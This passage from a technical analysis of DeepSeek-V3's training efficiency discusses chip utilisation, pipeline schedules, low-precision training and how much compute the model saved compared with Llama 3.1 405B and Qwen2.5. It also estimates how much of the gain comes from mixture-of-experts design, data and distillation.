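The four-server limit can exclude an expert that would otherwise be among a token's top eight. Zhao and colleagues say the team tested the effect on accuracy but give no figures. DeepSeek-V4 dropped the limit.

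### Useful FLOP per chip

Dividing the 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of pre-training by 2.664 million GPU-hours gives about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second per chip. In the network section of their paper, Zhao and colleagues report a measured throughput of 272.8 billion tokens per day for the cluster, or 1,542 per second per chip. At 222 billion FLOP per token, this is also about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second per chip.

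Epoch AI considered its MFU estimate of 23% unspectacular and wrote that the real mystery was why the run had cost so much, rather than so little. The table compares that estimate with the other values and gives the peak throughput used for each. Epoch AI assumed the PCIe version of the H800, which is slower than the SXM version that DeepSeek used.

| Calculation | Useful FLOP per second per chip | Peak used | MFU |
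|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, without attention | 3.4 × 10¹⁴ | FP8, PCIe: 15 × 10¹⁴ | 23% |
| Same rate, correct chip | 3.4 × 10¹⁴ | FP8, SXM: 19.8 × 10¹⁴ | 17% |
| Zhao and colleagues, attention to earlier tokens only | 3.85 × 10¹⁴ | BF16, SXM: 9.9 × 10¹⁴ | 39% |
| Zhao and colleagues, attention between all pairs | 4.32 × 10¹⁴ | BF16, SXM: 9.9 × 10¹⁴ | 44% |
| Zhao and colleagues' lower rate, FP8 peak | 3.85 × 10¹⁴ | FP8, SXM: 19.8 × 10¹⁴ | 19% |

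The chips worked at the same speed in every row. Neither peak is a perfect baseline, because the run used both formats. The BF16 percentages overstate utilisation because they include the speed gained from 8-bit arithmetic, while the FP8 percentages understate it because some of the work had to stay in 16 or 32 bits.

Epoch AI's question becomes more pressing with the correct chip, and the model's design explains much of the answer. Its experts are small, so their matrices are small too. In Nvidia's tests, each expert received only about 128 tokens at a time, while tensor cores need thousands to approach peak throughput. The pipeline bubble and the processor units reserved for communication reduced throughput further.

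Nvidia's results suggest that DeepSeek did well under these conditions. In 2026, Nvidia engineers trained the same design on 1,024 H100s with 8-bit arithmetic and reached 1,412 tokens per second per chip. DeepSeek's rate of 1,542 was 9% higher, even though its chips had slower links. The comparison isn't exact, because DeepSeek used nearly twice as many sequences per step, which makes the bubble a smaller part of the total time. Still, a low percentage of peak speed seems normal for this kind of model on this generation of chips.

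### Released code and later replacements

DeepSeek published its code for FP8 multiplication, communication between experts, and DualPipe. Nous Research's *Field Notes on Scaling MoE Expert Parallelism with DeepEP* describes adding the communication code, DeepEP, to its own training software. PyTorch's *Enabling Up to 41% Faster Pre-training* reports that DeepEP made training DeepSeek-V3's design 32% faster than the standard method on 256 Nvidia B200 chips. Using 8-bit numbers for the experts as well raised the gain to 41%, so the number format added about 7% to the speed.

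Qi, Wan and colleagues soon simplified DualPipe in *DualPipe could be better without the Dual* (2025). They pointed out that the two halves of the schedule mirror each other, so chips at opposite ends of the pipeline hold the same stages. They cut the schedule in half and folded it into a V shape, which removes the second copy of the parameters. For 16 devices, their formula gives a bubble of 15 units on the assumptions above, compared with DualPipe's 14. Traffic between stages doubles, but it is small compared with traffic between experts. DeepSeek adopted this version as DualPipeV.

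The pairing scheme that Nvidia used on the H100 builds on ordinary 1F1B and needs no second copy either. Nvidia found it faster than DualPipeV with the model divided into many small stages. *Introducing Piper* (2026), from the SyFI group at the University of Washington, presents a system for programming such schedules, with DualPipeV as an example. Schedules developed after DeepSeek's original one have therefore continued to pair forward and backward work.

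Nvidia's newer GB200 systems connect 72 chips with fast links, so all 64 chips that share a layer's experts fit in one system. Communication then takes about 20% of a training step before any optimisation, compared with 40–60% on H100s, and Nvidia's best configuration for DeepSeek-V3 on the GB200 doesn't overlap communication with computation. In 2026, Nvidia reported 1,648 trillion FLOP per second per chip on the later GB300, about four times DeepSeek's rate on the H800. Software improvements alone had sped up training on the GB300 by a factor of 1.5 within six months.

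*Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes a 12-billion-parameter model that Nvidia trained on 10 trillion tokens in its 4-bit format, NVFP4. The model's loss closely followed that of an 8-bit version trained by a method based partly on DeepSeek's, though a small gap appeared late in training.

The gap is clearer when 4-bit training is compared with BF16. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) reports that better handling of outliers reduced the gap from 0.94% to 0.59% in a 1.3-billion-parameter model. By the same rough conversion, 0.59% corresponds to about 12% of the compute, so 4-bit training has to be at least that much faster than BF16 to be worthwhile.

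*What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026) tracked the training of 8-billion-parameter models over a trillion tokens and found that short tests catch catastrophic instability but can miss accuracy losses that emerge late. DeepSeek's FP8 comparisons had a similar limitation because they covered at most 1.33 trillion tokens, while the final run used 14.8 trillion.

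## Comparisons with other models: how much less compute for the same ability

In July 2024, five months before DeepSeek-V3 came out, Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model and the largest open-weight model of its time. Meta's report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), puts the model's pre-training compute at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The six-FLOP rule gives the same total for 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens. Meta's model card, which Microsoft Azure's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* reproduces, lists 30.84 million Nvidia H100 GPU-hours.

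| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters used per token | 405 billion | 37 billion | 10.9 |
| Training tokens | 15.6 trillion | 14.8 trillion | 1.05 |
| Pre-training FLOP | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 11.5 |
| GPU-hours, all stages | 30.84 million | 2.788 million | 11.1 |
| Useful FLOP per chip-hour | 1.23 × 10¹⁸ | 1.18 × 10¹⁸ | 1.04 |

DeepSeek's chips did about as much useful work per hour as Meta's, so the saving in GPU-hours came almost entirely from needing fewer FLOP. The GPU-hour totals therefore mostly measure the difference between the models, although Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, calls them a raw measure of infrastructure efficiency.

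Speeds measured during training were also close. Meta reports 400 trillion FLOP per second per chip on 16,384 chips, between the 385 and 432 trillion that Zhao and colleagues give for DeepSeek-V3.

The conditions were very different, though. Meta's chips had faster links, and Meta chose a dense design partly because it trains more stably than a mixture of experts. DeepSeek had to move tokens between experts over slower links, but it used only 2,048 chips and much larger batches. Each DeepSeek chip handled about 31,000 tokens per step, compared with about 1,000 for Meta's, so pipeline bubbles took up a smaller share of the time. When Meta doubled its chips from 8,192 without enlarging the batch, each chip's speed fell by 7%.

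FP8 and overlapping communication let DeepSeek's mixture of experts do about as much computation per GPU-hour as a dense model. The earlier estimates were a 15–22% gain from FP8 and a factor of 1.4–1.6 from overlap. If these gains multiply, pre-training without them would have taken 4.3–5.2 million GPU-hours. Llama would then have used six or seven times as many GPU-hours as DeepSeek-V3, instead of 11 times as many.

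### Test results

DeepSeek compared base models (models before post-training), using the same software and settings for each. The table also includes Qwen2.5 72B, a dense model from the Chinese company Alibaba. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, MATH contains competition math problems, NaturalQuestions tests factual knowledge, and RACE-High tests reading comprehension.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B | Qwen2.5 72B |
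|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training FLOP | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 7.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Pile, bits per byte (lower is better) | 0.548 | 0.542 | 0.638 |
| MMLU | 87.1 | 84.4 | 85.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 64.4 | 52.8 | 58.3 |
| GSM8K | 89.3 | 83.5 | 88.3 |
| MATH | 61.6 | 49.0 | 54.4 |
| HumanEval | 65.2 | 54.9 | 53.0 |
| NaturalQuestions | 40.0 | 41.5 | 33.2 |
| RACE-High | 51.3 | 56.8 | 50.3 |

DeepSeek ran 31 tests besides the Pile and treated gaps of up to 0.3 points as ties. By that standard, DeepSeek-V3 beat Llama on 20, tied on six and lost on five. It won every mathematics and programming test, while Llama won on some tests of reading comprehension, factual questions and everyday reasoning. A different selection of tests could therefore have made the two models look closer.

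If the two models were equally capable, DeepSeek-V3's compute-equivalent gain over Llama would be the compute ratio of 11.5. But DeepSeek-V3 is slightly worse at predicting text, with a loss 1.1% higher, so its gain by that measure is smaller. If loss scales as compute to the power −0.05, a model like Llama would need about 3.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match DeepSeek-V3's loss, or nine times what DeepSeek-V3 used.

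That rule lets the loss fall towards zero, but some of any text is unpredictable. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, use a later formula in which the loss can't fall below 1.69:

compute = 5.4 × 10¹⁹ ÷ (loss − 1.69)^6.5

At Llama's compute, this formula gives a loss of 1.816. Reaching a loss 1.1% higher, 1.836, takes 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is only 4.4 times DeepSeek-V3's compute. Neither formula was fitted to Llama's own data, so this comparison can only narrow the gain to roughly four to nine times. In mathematics and programming, the gain is more than 11.5 times, since DeepSeek-V3 scored higher with less compute.

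### Smaller dense models

Qwen2.5 used about a fifth of Llama 3.1 405B's training compute, yet scored higher on MMLU, MMLU-Pro, GSM8K and MATH. Qwen2.5 is a dense model with ordinary grouped-query attention, so much of the advantage over Llama on these tests that DeepSeek-V3 shows may come from data and training choices that don't depend on DeepSeek-V3's new architecture.

DeepSeek-V3's compute saving over Qwen2.5 was much smaller. DeepSeek-V3 used 2.4 times less compute by the six-FLOP rule, or 1.9 times less by Zhao and colleagues' per-token figures, which include attention. It also scored higher on every test in the table, so the compute-equivalent gain should be larger than these ratios. The exact gain is hard to estimate because the training data also differed here. Qwen2.5's poor result on the Pile, alongside its strong mathematics scores, suggests that its data prepared it better for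 some tests than for others.

Epoch AI made a similar comparison with Llama 3 70B, which used about twice as much compute as DeepSeek-V3 and scored well below it. Llama 3.1 70B used 7.0 million GPU-hours, 2.5 times DeepSeek-V3's total. In Meta's tests, the post-trained version scored 66.4 on MMLU-Pro and 46.7 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. DeepSeek-V3 scored 75.9 and 59.1 in DeepSeek's tests. The two companies' testing methods seem comparable, since they published identical scores for Llama 3.1 405B on both benchmarks.

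In Meta's own results, the largest Llama scored only 4.4 points higher on GPQA and 2.6 points higher on MMLU than the 70-billion-parameter version, despite using about six times as much compute. When returns diminish this quickly, even a modest improvement in design or data can replace a large amount of compute.

All these models are much less capable than the best models of late 2026, which often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

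### Whether the saving was exceptional

Some people doubted DeepSeek's compute figures because the model seemed too good to have been trained with so little compute. Epoch AI, which accepted the figures, attributed the model's results to algorithmic progress. It pointed out that Llama 3 70B lacked many of DeepSeek-V3's architectural innovations, and said DeepSeek might also have had better data. Even so, Epoch AI's best guess was that DeepSeek remained about six months behind the leading American companies in software efficiency. It based this on comparing the base model with their models.

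Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion in January 2025, praising DeepSeek's innovations but calling the model's cost "on trend". He estimated that the cost of a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year. He compared DeepSeek-V3 with American models developed about a year earlier and counted its somewhat weaker performance as another factor of two, so by his reasoning a cost eight times lower would be normal.

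Amodei also said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Eight times DeepSeek's $5.576 million is about $45 million, which is consistent with his figure. But Anthropic didn't publish the model's FLOP or GPU-hours, so outsiders can't check the comparison. Amodei also runs a competitor of DeepSeek and was arguing for export controls on chips to China.

The trend can't explain the gap with Llama 3.1 405B. If costs fall fourfold per year, they fall by a factor of only 1.8 in five months, far less than even the lowest estimate of DeepSeek-V3's gain. Amodei's view and the Llama comparison are compatible if Llama was inefficient for its date, and the results for Qwen2.5 suggest that it was.

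Steven Byrnes (2026) disputes the trend itself in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. A fourfold improvement every year for seven years would come to about 16,000 times, which he considers implausible. Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who says he has no experience of training language models, estimates that improvements to the core learning method since 2018 have reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten. His estimate excludes both the Transformer, the basic design of nearly all language models, and a later correction to the balance between parameters and data.

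Byrnes suspects that higher estimates count some hardware work twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, its utilisation drops from 60% to 40%, and its engineers bring it back to 60%. Counting the recovery as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain on top of the added compute would exaggerate progress. In the comparison with Llama, the work on FP8 and overlap similarly made up for the difficulty of training a mixture of experts, so it adds nothing to the factor of 11. Byrnes also argues that such optimisations are limited, because utilisation can't exceed 100% and a number can't take less than one bit.

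Gundlach and colleagues question the idea of a single rate of progress. An earlier study estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues found that some improvements save more as compute grows, especially the switch to Transformers from LSTMs, an older design. Successive mixture-of-experts models appear to improve by 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, even if they differ only in size, but they show the same gain each year over a dense Transformer of equal compute. The choice of baseline therefore matters as much for estimates of long-run progress as it does for DeepSeek-V3.

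### The share due to model design

Among DeepSeek's techniques, the mixture of experts is the strongest candidate for the largest contribution, but estimates of its effect vary widely.

Gundlach and colleagues estimate from earlier studies that mixtures of experts are at most twice as compute-efficient as dense models. They note that one study, OLMoE, found larger gains but didn't compare models at equal compute. Lambert, whose team built OLMoE, cites it as evidence that mixtures of experts do better per FLOP. Byrnes also starts from a factor of two, but at a commenter's suggestion raises it to perhaps three for DeepSeek-V3's more refined mixture of experts.

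Multiplying the gains described earlier (2× for a basic mixture of experts, 1.35× for smaller experts and 1.10–1.15× for load balancing) gives a similar result, about 3×. But experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that multiplying gains in this way overestimates the total. They changed one component at a time in a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and measured how much compute each change saved.

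| Changes | Product of separate gains | Measured together |
|---|---|---|
| Four improvements to the Transformer after 2017 | 3.55 | 1.33 |
| The same, plus the switch from an LSTM | 21.7 | 7.9 |

Gundlach and colleagues compare putting an older component in a modern model to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car might run worse than the original Model T because its other parts don't suit the engine, so the test would overstate how much the modern engine contributes. DeepSeek's ablations also changed one component in an otherwise modern model. But Gundlach and colleagues tested none of DeepSeek's techniques and used tiny models, so the size of the shortfall may not apply to DeepSeek's models.

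Scaling laws for recent designs point to a larger gain from the mixture of experts. Tian and colleagues trained more than 300 models and found that the gain over dense models grows as the share of active experts shrinks and as compute increases. Expert size has a smaller effect, and the best size stayed about the same across compute budgets. DeepSeek-V3 activates nine of the 257 experts in a layer, counting the shared one, or 3.5%. With its expert size and compute, their formula gives

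(0.035 + 0.0163)^−0.83 ≈ 12.

The 0.0163 is a fitted constant, and the exponent depends on compute and expert size. At 10²² FLOP, the same design would have an exponent of −0.64 and a gain of 6.7. This is close to the roughly sevenfold saving Tian and colleagues measured in their large test, where 3.4% of the experts were active.

The increase from seven to 12 is much less certain. The formula was fitted mostly to runs that used at most 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about a ten-thousandth of DeepSeek-V3's compute. The extrapolation also assumes that the advantage keeps growing with scale. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) describes conditions under which adding experts mainly changes the constant in a scaling law rather than its exponent. Under those conditions, the gain would be the same at every size.

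The estimate of a twofold gain is probably too low for DeepSeek-V3, because Gundlach and colleagues looked only at innovations up to 2023 and left out newer ways of increasing the number of experts. A three- to sevenfold gain seems more likely. That could explain most of DeepSeek-V3's advantage over Llama in text prediction, but not its lead in mathematics and programming.

### Data and distillation

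Better data is the main alternative explanation for that lead. Meta reported that about 25% of Llama 3's training tokens were mathematics and reasoning, and 17% were code. DeepSeek didn't publish the proportions for DeepSeek-V3, and they may not have been larger. The quality of its mathematical text could matter more than the quantity.

Meta added the training problems from GSM8K and MATH at the end of pre-training to test how much targeted data can raise scores. This improved the 8-billion-parameter Llama's results by 24.0% on GSM8K and 6.4% on MATH, but the improvement for the 405-billion-parameter model was negligible. Small amounts of test-like data are therefore unlikely to explain a 12-point lead on MATH between models this capable, though billions of tokens of better mathematical text might.

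Estimates suggest that better data could save as much compute as better model design. Gundlach and colleagues cite a study in which most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another in compute efficiency, while a newer one had a claimed tenfold gain. Byrnes considers nanochat, a small model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019 at about 1/600 of the cost. He roughly guesses that better data accounts for a factor of eight, cheaper hardware for six, better learning methods for five and optimisation for 2.5.

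After pre-training, DeepSeek also trained V3 on another model's outputs, a method called distillation. It generated answers to mathematics, programming and logic problems with an internal version of R1, its model that reasons at length before answering. In a test on an earlier model, DeepSeek-V2.5, distillation raised the score on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark, from 74.6 to 83.2. It also doubled the average length of the answers, which increased the compute needed to run the model.

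The finished DeepSeek-V3 beat Llama 3.1 405B by 16.4 points on MATH-500. Distillation from R1 could explain about half of that lead if it had a similar effect on DeepSeek-V3. It can't explain the base models' results, because it took place after the base model was trained. DeepSeek-V3's GPU-hours don't include the compute used to train R1.

Some people also suspect that DeepSeek trained on outputs from OpenAI's models, which OpenAI's terms forbid competitors from doing. Lambert says this is hard to prove because so much ChatGPT text is now on the web, where developers can collect it unintentionally. Such text could have improved the base model as well as the finished one. Llama's pre-training data stops at the end of 2023, so it probably contains less ChatGPT text, but no published test measures how much this mattered.
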